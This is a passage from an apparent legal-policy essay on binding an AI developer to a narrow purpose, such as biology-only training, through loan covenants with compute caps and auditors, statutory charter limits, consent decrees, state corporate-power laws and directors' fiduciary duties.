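Some of the subsidiaries had to have two independent managers, and neither the subsidiary nor its parent could start a bankruptcy without both managers' consent. Corporation Service Company had supplied at least two people who served on the boards of more than 150 of the subsidiaries. General Growth dismissed them from many of those boards but did not tell them until after the bankruptcy filings. It replaced them with two people experienced in complex business decisions, and the boards then voted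 for bankruptcy.

Lenders to about 20 of the subsidiaries asked Gropper to dismiss those cases as bad-faith filings. He refused. He reasoned that a company doesn't have to be insolvent to enter Chapter 11, and that these companies had good grounds to doubt that they could refinance. He added that their managers could consider the whole group's interests, because each subsidiary's loan was made on the assumption that either the subsidiary or its parent would find new money when the loan came due.

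The independent managers did not protect the lenders as the lenders had hoped, because of how the agreements defined the managers' duties. The agreements required the managers, "to the extent permitted by law", to consider only the interests of the company, including its creditors. They also gave the managers duties like those of a Delaware corporation's directors. Under Delaware law, directors of a solvent corporation act for the corporation and its shareholders, and here the shareholder was ultimately General Growth. Gropper concluded that a lender was mistaken if it thought an independent manager could serve only to vote no on its behalf.

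He called the dismissals "admittedly surreptitious", but the lenders conceded that nothing in the companies' documents prohibited them. The replacements may not have changed the result, since the original managers also voted for bankruptcy where they still had seats.

The lenders kept some protection. They received interest and claims on other assets in return for Gropper letting the group use the subsidiaries' surplus cash. He also stressed that his ruling did not allow anyone to pool the subsidiaries' assets and debts with the parent's. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2010), he later approved a plan to restructure about $11.6 billion of loans on 110 properties.

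For someone designing an AI developer's legal structure, the case is better evidence about independent directors than about limits on activities, because the subsidiaries entered bankruptcy but did not enter another line of business. American courts are also wary of private agreements that keep a company out of bankruptcy, but they have no similar reason to be wary of one that keeps a company out of the chatbot market.

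Lawyers responded by trying to make the independent directors harder to replace or redirect. Under the settlements described in Arnold & Porter (2009), each subsidiary needed two independent directors approved by the lender or supplied by a professional firm. An American Bankruptcy Institute article proposed requiring notice and having independent managers owe their duties to the company and its creditors, not its parent. Many of these subsidiaries were limited liability companies, which have wide freedom under Delaware law to rewrite their managers' duties. Corporations have much less freedom to rewrite their directors' duty of loyalty.

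The biology developer's strong clause has a similar gap. Rule 6 requires an independent reviewer's approval in doubtful cases but doesn't stop the board from dismissing a strict reviewer and hiring a lenient one. The founders can close this gap by requiring 30 days' notice and the guardian charity's consent before the board replaces the reviewer.

### Who could play the lender's part?

A frontier AI developer depends on several outsiders who could demand a contractual restriction in return for what they supply. The table gives each one's likely position, though a particular contract could change it.

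| Outsider | What it could forbid | How it could detect a breach | Which way its interest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Training above a compute cap | Its own meters, but only for its own chips | Usually against the limit, because larger models need more chips |
| Chip supplier | Resale, or use in forbidden training | Inspections or software reports, if the contract allows them | Against the limit, because it wants to sell more chips |
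| Stockholder who invests for profit | New lines of business without its consent | A board seat or access to the accounts | Against the limit once the new business looks profitable |
| Lender | Any business outside the agreed purpose | Regular reports and audits | For the limit if the new business is risky, but against it if the borrower needs the income to repay |
| Donor | Spending the gift outside its purpose | Reports before each payment | For the limit, but with little power after the last payment |
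| Government customer | Sales to hostile states or weaker safeguards | Security inspections and audits | For limits that protect it, but against those that restrict its own use |

A donor comes closest to sharing the founders' aim. It can pay in yearly instalments and stop if the developer trains a forbidden model, but a gift large enough to matter to a biology charity may be small compared with what investors offer a frontier developer. A health ministry could similarly place orders on the condition that the biology developer stays in biology, but a defence ministry might use its orders to press for an end to the ban on military customers.

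A cloud provider has more immediate power, since a developer can't train without chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed xAI. Musk wrote online that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the press release didn't include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

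SpaceX may not need such a condition, because either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a reduced fee at the start. SpaceX would lose about $15 billion a year by ending the agreements, unless it found another customer.

SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. In his *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity, and saw the condition as a new risk to Anthropic's compute supply. A provider that is also a competitor might tolerate a dangerous model for years because of the rent, then object to a safe one that threatened its own product. A definite limit, such as a compute cap, checked by an outside auditor, would give the provider less discretion to do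 either.

### A covenant for the biology developer

Suppose a health foundation lends the biology developer $200 million at 5% interest, secured on its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The foundation is separate from the charity that holds the guardian share, since a mission guardian should have no financial stake. The developer, the foundation and the cloud provider all sign these terms:

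> (1) For ten years, even if it repays the loan sooner, the company shall train only biological models, as its charter now defines them. It shall not use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, including those used to train any model it builds on.
>
> (2) The company shall train only on chips from providers that have signed this agreement. At least 30 days before any training run, it shall give an independent auditor a plan and access to the training data. During the run, the provider shall send the auditor weekly records of chip use.
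>
> (3) If the company breaks rule 1, it shall stop training and using the model at once. It then has ten days to delete every copy and let the auditor confirm this. It may cure only one breach in this way.
>
> (4) If the company does not cure a breach, the foundation may demand immediate repayment and enforce its security, and the provider shall suspend the company's training until the auditor confirms the deletion.
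>
> (5) The parties shall not change or waive rules 1 to 5 without the written consent of the holder of the guardian share, who may enforce them in court.

The auditor can estimate a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 4,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform about 1.4 × 10²³ a day and reach the cap after 72 days. At that pace, the weekly records would give the auditor plenty of warning. With 40,000 chips, the company would reach the cap in about a week, perhaps before the first record arrived, so the auditor also needs the plan in advance.

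Chip records don't show what kind of model the company is training, and a forbidden chatbot like Llama 2 could stay well under the cap. To enforce the first part of rule 1, the auditor has to inspect the training data and test what the model produces. A company might show the auditor one set of data and train on another, so the auditor should be able to examine the training run itself.

A cure period gives a borrower time to fix a breach before the lender acts. Some of General Growth's mortgages allowed 60 days to make up a missed payment before a specialist took over the loan. A late payment does little damage in that time, but 60 days would be enough to sell a forbidden model or use its answers to train another. Rule 3 therefore requires the company to stop at once and allows the ten days only for deletion.

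The consequence also has to be larger than the reward for breaking the rule. If the foundation could only raise the interest rate, as the Tucson lender did, the company would pay about $8.5 million more a year. The chatbot in the earlier example would earn $400 million a year, so the company would break the rule and pay the extra interest. Even if the foundation could demand immediate repayment, that would take only half a year's income from the chatbot, and a new investor might be willing to supply the money. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the foundation can't rely on writing a billion-dollar fine into the contract.

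Suspending the company's access to the chips is therefore the most important remedy. It works only if the provider obeys despite losing rent, and only if the company can't easily move elsewhere. Under Rule 2, moving to a provider that hasn't signed is a further breach, and the foundation or the charity could seek an injunction to stop it. Rule 1 lasts for ten years because an ordinary loan covenant ends when the debt is repaid, which would let investors who wanted the chatbot end the restriction by paying off $200 million.

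The foundation may still hesitate to act, because demanding its money back could close the biology laboratory it wanted to support. If the company files for bankruptcy, the foundation would normally have to wait before seizing the weights, as General Growth's lenders had to wait for their properties. The foundation should also promise not to sell the weights to any buyer who refuses to accept the same limits.

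### What the parties can agree to undo

OpenAI's deal with Microsoft included a compute cap, though it restricted Microsoft, the investor. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the deal barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

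OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to limit a rival, but it also needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* described Microsoft as withholding that approval to gain leverage over their contract. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that Microsoft could pursue AGI alone. OpenAI said that compute thresholds would still apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, but that the thresholds were far larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

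OpenAI and Microsoft also kept rewriting a clause that made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. At one stage, according to Willison, their documents tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion. The October 2025 terms left that decision to an independent expert panel. In 2026 the companies dropped the clause, along with Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's products through its cloud. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract, and the new terms settled the issue.

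The parties to a contract can normally do this whenever they all agree. Without rule 5, the biology developer could offer the foundation a higher interest rate and the provider a larger order if they agreed to drop the compute cap. The guardian charity couldn't object and might never hear about it.

American and British law both allow a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce it. The drafter should state that right expressly and require the outsider's consent to changes, because otherwise the parties may be able to amend the contract before the outsider acts. Rule 5 does both for the charity. If the charity and the other three agree to remove the cap, a scientist who joined the company because of it has no right under the contract to stop them.

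## Limits set by statute, licence or court order

The parties to the biology developer's loan agreement can drop its compute cap if they and the guardian charity all agree, but they could not agree among themselves to drop a limit set by legislators or a judge. Legislators can still rewrite a statute, a regulator can interpret it more generously, and a company can lobby for both. American banks, the mortgage company Fannie Mae and the telephone company AT&T have each spent decades under limits of this kind.

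| Company | What it may not do | Who supervises it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national bank | Anything outside "the business of banking" | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Orders to stop, fines, loss of the charter |
| A company that controls a bank | Own or run most non-financial businesses | Federal Reserve | Orders to sell the business, daily fines, criminal charges |
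| Fannie Mae | Lend directly to home buyers, or offer a new product without approval | Federal Housing Finance Agency | Orders to stop, and fines of up to $2 million a day for the worst breaches |
| AT&T, 1956 to 1983 | Most business other than regulated communications | Justice Department and a federal court | Punishment for contempt of court |

### The business of banking

A national bank gets its charter from the federal government, and its stockholders can't vote to give it powers beyond those in the National Bank Act. The act allows listed activities, such as taking deposits, making loans and dealing in coin and bullion, and the incidental powers "necessary to carry on the business of banking".

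In the 1960s the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency let national banks offer travel services, and a Massachusetts bank set up a travel agency. Independent travel agents sued. In *Arnold Tours v. Camp* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that they could sue as competitors. Two years later a federal appeals court held the travel business unlawful, because a bank's incidental activities must be convenient or useful to one of its express powers and the travel business was not.

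The case offers an answer to Tallarita's worry that nobody has both the power and the motive to enforce an AI company's purpose. A travel agent losing customers to a bank has a good reason to sue. A statute that confined AI developers to named activities could give their competitors the same right to sue, though some competitors would probably use it to delay harmless products.

Banks have gained more freedom since then. In a 1995 case about NationsBank, the Supreme Court let national banks sell annuities, which are contracts that pay a regular income. It held that "the business of banking" extends beyond the activities listed in the act and that the OCC has reasonable discretion over how far. The OCC has used that discretion in both directions. In July 2020 it said banks could hold cryptocurrency for customers, in November 2021 it told them to get its permission first, and in March 2025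 it dropped that requirement. Congress had not changed the definition of banking. (Courts may now examine such decisions more closely, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.)

Under section 4 of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that controls a bank generally can't own a non-financial business, whether directly or through another subsidiary. Control includes holding 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares. A chatbot maker that bought such a stake would have to sell either the stake or the chatbot business. The Pennsylvania Railroad got around the limits in its charter by using a second company, and section 4 prevents banks from doing the same.

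A new bank holding company normally has two years to sell businesses the law forbids it to own, and the Federal Reserve can extend this to five. In 1998 the bank group Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned a large insurer that the merged company could not keep under existing law. The companies kept the insurer during the grace period and lobbied to change the law. In 1999 Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which let well-run bank groups own insurers and securities firms. A frontier AI developer with similar political influence might also enter a forbidden business and hope that legislators would permit it before the deadline.

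The separation of banking from ordinary commerce has lasted better. Walmart applied for a bank in Utah in 2005, under an exception for lenders called industrial banks, but withdrew in 2007 after strong opposition. Much of it came from other banks, so competitors had again helped to defend the limit.

### Fannie Mae's mortgages

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, which gives them money to lend again. Its charter is a federal statute, so when Congress made it a stockholder-owned company in 1968, the new owners got no power to amend its purpose. The charter bars Fannie Mae from making mortgage loans itself and limits the size of the loans it can buy. In 2026, the limit for a single-family home is $832,750 in most areas.

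Congress moved this boundary in 1970, when it let Fannie Mae buy mortgages without government insurance. The boundary became less clear in 1995, when Fannie Mae introduced Desktop Underwriter, a program that tells a lender whether a borrower's application meets Fannie Mae's standards. The lender still makes the loan, but the program does much of the assessment. In 1999 lenders and mortgage insurers formed a lobby to resist what they saw as Fannie Mae's expansion into their business. The biology developer's clause could become unclear in the same way if the developer builds a language component into a protein model.

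Since 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have needed the Federal Housing Finance Agency's approval to offer a new product. The agency considers whether the company's charter allows the product, and whether the product serves the public interest and is consistent with the company's financial safety. The public has 30 days to comment, and the agency then has 30 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the company can offer the product.

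In 2024 Freddie Mac asked to buy second mortgages, which are additional loans on homes that already have a mortgage. The agency approved an 18-month trial capped at $2.5 billion. The biology developer's independent reviewer could handle a borderline case such as the misuse monitor the same way, by allowing one small model for a year and then examining what the company did with it.

The limit did not keep either company safe. In September 2008 the agency took control of both after heavy losses on mortgages, and the Treasury eventually gave them about $191 billion. They had stayed in the mortgage business but taken too much risk within it. A company limited to biology could similarly stay within its limit and still train a model that designs poisons.

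### The decree that confined AT&T

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone network, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. It accused them of monopolising telephone equipment and asked the court to separate the two companies. The parties settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its existing patents, most of them free of charge, and limit its business to regulated communications.

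The decree exempted work for the federal government, so AT&T could build missile systems for the army but could not sell computers to offices. Founders most worried about military work would have wanted the opposite rule.

Because of the word "regulated", the boundary depended on the decisions of another agency, the Federal Communications Commission. As telephone networks began to carry computer data, communications became hard to distinguish from computing. In 1980 the Commission decided that AT&T could sell computing services and equipment through a separate subsidiary, even though the Commission would not regulate their prices. The next year, a federal judge accepted that the decree allowed this.

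In 1982 AT&T settled a second antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, and in return the government agreed to remove the 1956 restriction. The new decree barred the local companies from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services. Judge Harold Greene spent years deciding the local companies' requests for exceptions. He lifted the ban on information services in 1991, and Congress replaced the remaining restrictions with a statute in 1996.

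The 1956 consent decree limited AT&T's business, and the company's stockholders had no power to remove that limit. The Justice Department, which had wanted to break up AT&T and accepted the limit instead, could agree to lift it. It did so in 1982 in exchange for the breakup. Judges had to approve the terms, but outsiders who valued the original restriction had little say.

### Patents or the business restriction?

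In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of the 1956 decree, which covered 7,820 patents held by the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies. They compared these patents with other companies' patents of the same age and technology that had been cited about as often before the lawsuit. A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so citations by unrelated companies roughly measure how much others used Bell's inventions.

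After 1956 those citations rose for Bell's patents relative to the comparison group. An earlier working-paper version of the study put the increase at 17% over the first five years and valued the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion. More than two-thirds of the increase came from small or young companies and individual inventors. The economists found no increase within telecommunications, which they attribute to AT&T's continuing control of the market. Rivals could use its patents for free but had few customers for telephone equipment.

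The study mainly measures the effect of free patents, so it doesn't establish that confining a powerful company helps others innovate. The restriction on AT&T's business began on the same day as the free licensing. An inventor who used a Bell patent to make hearing aids paid no royalty and also knew that AT&T could not enter the hearing-aid market. In telecommunications, where AT&T could still compete, inventors got the free patents but citations did not rise. The comparison suggests that free licences do little where the owner still dominates the market. No group of inventors got the restriction without the patents, so the study can't show what a business restriction would achieve alone.

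A court order confining an AI developer to biology might therefore bring no similar gain unless it also required the developer to share its technology. If the model were dangerous, compulsory sharing could defeat the purpose of the limit.

### Withdrawing a power from every corporation

A state can also change what corporations in general may do. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that a corporate charter was a contract that a state could not rewrite on its own. Justice Story pointed out that a state granting a charter could reserve the right to change it later, and states began to do so. Delaware makes its corporation code part of every Delaware corporation's charter and keeps the right to amend the code.

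In 2026 Hawaii and Montana used this authority to take away corporations' power to spend money on elections. They wanted to get around *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on independent political messages. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, developed the theory behind both laws. KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics* (2026) quotes the think tank's argument that "without the power to do so, the right to do so has no meaning".

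Hawaii's Act 11, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It gives a corporation the purpose of engaging in any lawful business, "not including election activity or ballot-issue activity". Hawaii's ordinary rule, like Delaware's section 124, normally keeps a corporation's unauthorised acts valid, but Act 11 makes election spending void. The state can suspend a company that breaks the law, bar it from public contracts, revoke its charter or dissolve it.

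Montana banned corporate spending on elections in 1912, after mining magnates had dominated the state's politics, but the US Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2012 (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Campaigners who wanted to keep corporate money out again first proposed a constitutional amendment. Montana's supreme court blocked it in January 2026 because it would have made at least two changes that voters had to consider separately (Daily Inter Lake, 2026). The campaigners rewrote it as an ordinary statute, Initiative 194, which about 65% of voters approved on 3 November. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

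The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* goes further than Hawaii's wording in restoring the rule from *Ashbury*. A forbidden payment is void from the beginning, nobody can ratify it, and it "creates no enforceable rights, obligations, or defenses". A television station that sold a company an election advertisement presumably couldn't sue for its fee, much as Riche couldn't recover for the Belgian railway. The company that made the payment also loses limited liability and any other privilege granted by Montana. To get them back, it must at least give up the full sum it spent and certify that it will obey the law.

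A legislature could apply this method to AI by declaring that no corporation has the power to train a general-purpose model and that any contract to do so is void. A cloud provider would then have a strong reason to check what its customer was training, a reason it largely lacks under section 124. The provider might also refuse lawful work for fear of not being paid.

Montana's legislature can amend or repeal the initiative because it is only a statute. UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*, relaying a CNBC report, says the initiative's supporters would put the question to voters again in 2028 if the legislature did so.

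### The constitutional objections

Opponents sued over both laws in federal court. In Montana they filed on election night, before the Associated Press called the result, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs include the state Republican Party and the Frontier Institute, a policy group. They claim that the law violates freedom of speech, association and the press, and that it is too broad and too vague, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It* (Thomas, 2026). Groups that publish legislators' voting records, for example, fear that doing so could now count as illegal support for a candidate.

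Two lawsuits challenging Act 11 are pending in Hawaii before the same judge, Leslie Kobayashi. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced the second suit in September in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026). Both plaintiffs have asked Kobayashi to suspend the law while the cases continue. She heard the first request on 13 October and later cancelled a hearing on the second because she could decide it from the written arguments. She had ruled on neither as of 13 November, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), which is published by a group that supports the law.

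Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, has to defend Act 11 although she strongly opposed an earlier draft. In April her office told legislators that the bill was "likely impossible to defend" unless the Supreme Court overturned *Citizens United*. Her testimony, filed with that of Ando (2026), in *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*, raises three main objections:

- The bill removes a company's power to speak about elections but leaves its power to speak about other subjects. Courts are usually very strict about laws that single out speech by its content.
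- A state may not grant a benefit, such as limited liability, on the condition that the recipient gives up a constitutional right.
- Hawaii does not grant the powers of a company incorporated elsewhere, so it can't withdraw them.

The draft she criticised would have revoked every corporate power in Hawaii and then restored all but one, which she called dangerous. Legislators addressed some of her concerns, and the final act simply prohibits election spending. But that change doesn't answer any of the three objections. The first is especially hard to overcome, because the justices in *Citizens United* had already rejected the idea that speech loses protection when a corporation pays for it. If a state could avoid that ruling by calling its ban a definition of corporate power, it could presumably restrict newspapers the same way. Both laws exempt news and commentary, but the states' theory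 would not require that exemption.

A ban on training general-purpose models would raise more of a free-speech problem than most limits on an AI developer's business, because developers could argue that their code and their models' answers are protected speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but they often allow restrictions aimed at what the code does. A state could probably forbid a developer to rent out chips without raising a free-speech problem, because renting out chips is not speech.

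### Moving to another state

In the third objection, Lopez also identifies a practical weakness. A company can choose where to incorporate, regardless of where its offices and staff are. If Delaware withdrew the power to train general-purpose models, a developer incorporated there could convert into a Nevada or Texas corporation with the approval of its board and a majority of its voting stock. Its researchers could stay in California, and its chips could stay where they were. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in June 2024 after a stockholder vote.

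New Jersey lost companies this way. It was the leading home of large American corporations until 1913, when it passed strict antitrust laws known as the Seven Sisters and companies increasingly chose Delaware instead. New Jersey had repealed most of the laws by 1920 but never recovered its position. Delaware depends heavily on incorporation fees, so it has reason to avoid the same mistake.

Hawaii and Montana tried to prevent such moves by covering out-of-state companies that do business there. Both laws treat a company as doing business in the state if it pays for election activity there. If a final judgment limits Hawaii's clause on out-of-state companies in any way, the whole act becomes invalid, presumably because legislators did not want to stop local companies from spending while mainland ones continued. In Montana, the rest of the law would stay in force.

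Montana also reserves its harshest penalty for companies incorporated in the state. Suppose a Montana company and a Delaware company each spend $10,000 on an advertisement for a candidate in Montana. The Montana company loses its limited liability, so its owners might have to pay its debts. The Delaware company keeps the limited liability that Delaware gave it, because Initiative 194 affects only privileges that come from Montana law. Montana's attorney general can still ask a court to stop the spending and recover the money.

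A state avoids this difficulty when it regulates what any company does within its borders, because its authority then doesn't depend on having created the company. California, for example, could forbid the training of certain models in the state. A company there could not escape the ban by reincorporating in Texas, though it could move the training out of California. The federal government can set limits that a company can't escape by moving between states. A national bank can't move to a state with a wider definition of banking and use that definition while remaining a national bank, and section 4 applies to a company that controls a bank wherever the company is incorporated.

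Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 bill, the Accountable Capitalism Act, would have required American corporations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter. The bill mainly concerned directors' duties and employee seats on boards, but Congress could also use a federal charter to limit a company's lines of business. A developer could then escape the limits only by leaving the country, and Congress could still control its sales to American customers.

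### Proposals for AI developers

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply the history of banking, railways and telephones to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe the industry as a series of layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. A few companies dominate some layers, and a company that also operates in the next layer can favour its own business over its competitors. The paper proposes structural separation, which bars a company from operating in more than one layer. It also proposes rules that require companies to treat customers equally, and publicly owned computing.

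Separation would limit a company's lines of business. Depending on how legislators defined it, separation could keep a cloud company out of model development, or stop a developer from selling a consumer chatbot that competes with its customers' products. It would also deal with the problem of SpaceX supplying computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. But the proposal is meant to protect competition, and a company confined to developing models could still train the most powerful model it could afford. Separation could also make safety worse if a developer could no longer control how applications built on its model behaved.

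Licensing proposals focus more on safety. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from developers that broke safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Under these plans, a licence would depend on whether a developer was careful enough to build a powerful model, and would not restrict the developer to a field such as medicine or stop it from selling advertising.

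A licence could do that if legislators copied parts of the older systems. The biology developer's licence might authorise it "to train biological models and supply them to laboratories" and require the regulator's approval for any new product. As under section 4, the limit would cover its parent and subsidiaries. Competitors could challenge an approval in court, as the travel agents did. However, established developers could use the approval process against newcomers, a concern that critics of Altman's proposal raised at the time. A regulator would also have to judge technology that changes much faster than mortgages.

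No founder can create such a licence alone. A founder can only support legislation, which would bind the company's rivals as well.

### What current AI laws require

The main AI statutes in force or about to take effect regulate how developers behave. They don't say which businesses a developer may enter.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Largest fine for breaking them |
|---|---|---|
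| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; protect the model from theft; report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

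The developer pays these fines, not the directors who made the decision. The American fines are small for such companies. If the biology developer expected $400 million a year from a chatbot, a $1 million fine would be less than one day of that income.

California's SB 53 turns one kind of voluntary promise into a legal duty. A large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. But the developer chooses most of the content, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

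That gives a developer a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain describes it as weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level in certain dangerous capabilities. The new one omits this commitment. The older document also provides for outside evaluations, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older document remains in effect, but it is the newer one that OpenAI risks SB 53 penalties for breaking. Founders who want to make a promise enforceable under SB 53 should check which document contains it.

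The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's less restrictive law.

The EU's AI Act comes nearest to barring a developer from a line of business. It bans certain uses of AI, including systems that score people on their social behaviour and then treat them unfairly, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But a company can obey these rules and still sell advertising, launch a social app or rent out chips. The act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not stop a developer from drifting into military work.

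Most of these duties would probably not apply to the biology developer. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the developer's own cap. The EU's rules for frontier models apply only to general-purpose models, which the developer's charter forbids. If the developer broke its charter and trained a small chatbot, neither California's nor New York's law would apply to that model, and the EU would require documentation but would not require the company to return to biology.

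A court order could restrict a frontier AI developer sooner than new legislation. If California and OpenAI settled the state's suit over the July attack through a consent decree, the decree could limit OpenAI's activities, for example by banning it from testing cyberattack models without an outside monitor. A judge could punish a breach as contempt. OpenAI would presumably want something in return, just as AT&T accepted its limits in exchange for keeping Western Electric.

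## Personal liability of directors and officers

When a frontier AI developer breaks a rule, the company pays the fine, so the executive who chose to break it may lose nothing. The law can also hold that person liable. Delaware does so mainly when a director or officer knew their conduct was wrong, and even then an insurer often pays. Bankers and British directors face stricter rules, which legislators could adapt for AI.

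### When breaking the charter is disloyal

Directors and officers owe their company fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means acting honestly for the company's benefit. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors have met both duties and do not hold them liable merely because a decision turned out badly. If the biology developer's board spends $200 million on a protein model that doesn't work, the directors don't have to repay the money.

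The rule protects choices the board has authority to make. If the charter forbids general models, the board has no authority to choose one. The special protection for PBC directors shouldn't help either, because it covers how they balance interests. A director who knows about the ban and ignores it is arguably disloyal, even if they are trying to make the company richer.

Delaware's Court of Chancery reasoned similarly in *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007). Directors of the chip maker Maxim had allegedly broken a stockholder-approved plan on purpose by backdating share options, which made the options more valuable. The court treated this as bad faith, a form of disloyalty. A charter ranks above a share option plan, so knowingly breaking a charter should be at least as serious. But no well-known Delaware case seems to have made anyone pay for entering a forbidden line of business, probably because few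 charters forbid one.

An explosion at one of Massey Energy's coal mines killed 29 miners in 2010, and stockholders blamed the company's disregard for safety law. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), the judge, Leo Strine, wrote that nobody can be loyal to a Delaware company while knowingly making it break the law for profit. In *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, Pollman traces this duty to the requirement that a corporation's purpose be lawful. If knowingly breaching a purpose clause that requires only lawful business can be disloyal, knowingly breaching a narrower clause should be too. Directors of an AI developer whose clause limits it to biology could then be disloyal if they knowingly had it train a general model, even though training one is legal.

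Massey's stockholders still recovered nothing in the Delaware suit. Strine refused to block Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha, and the right to sue Massey's directors and officers passed to Alpha. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* reports that the court dismissed the case in 2017 because the stockholders had lost standing when the sale closed. Don Blankenship, the chief executive, left with about $12 million in severance. He later spent a year in prison after federal prosecutors separately convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules.

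The biology developer's founders could lose their claim in the same way. If a chatbot maker bought the company after a forbidden training run, it would acquire the right to sue the officer who approved the run but would have little reason to do so.

### The duty to monitor

Executives can also be disloyal if they make no effort to find out what their company is doing. This rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegedly illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention.

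Stockholders can bring a Caremark claim if the directors set up no such system, or if they had one but consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. In both cases the directors must have known that they weren't doing their job. Directors who honestly misjudge a warning aren't liable under this rule.

For years, claims that directors had neglected their duty of oversight nearly always failed. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened them. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations. The court replied that this didn't show that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety, and let the case continue. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*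 (2019) cautions that the ruling applied the existing duty to a risk central to the business, without greatly expanding that duty.

A stockholder in the biology developer could argue that staying in biology is just as central to a company that is not allowed to do anything else. The argument is untested, because Caremark claims usually concern breaches of outside law. Founders can strengthen it by writing into the charter that the board must receive a report before every large training run. A board that never asked for the reports would then have trouble claiming that it had tried to monitor whether the company stayed in biology.

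Laster (2023) extended the duty to monitor to officers, ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that they have the same duty as directors, but usually only within their own area. Stockholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The biology developer's head of research, but generally not its head of sales, would therefore have to act after learning that a protein model's training data was filling up with novels and computer code.

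Bad faith was unusually easy to infer in Fairhurst's case because the company had disciplined Fairhurst himself for harassing an employee. AI executives will rarely leave such clear evidence. If OpenAI's responders honestly thought they didn't need to stop the suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack, they weren't disloyal, though they may have been careless.

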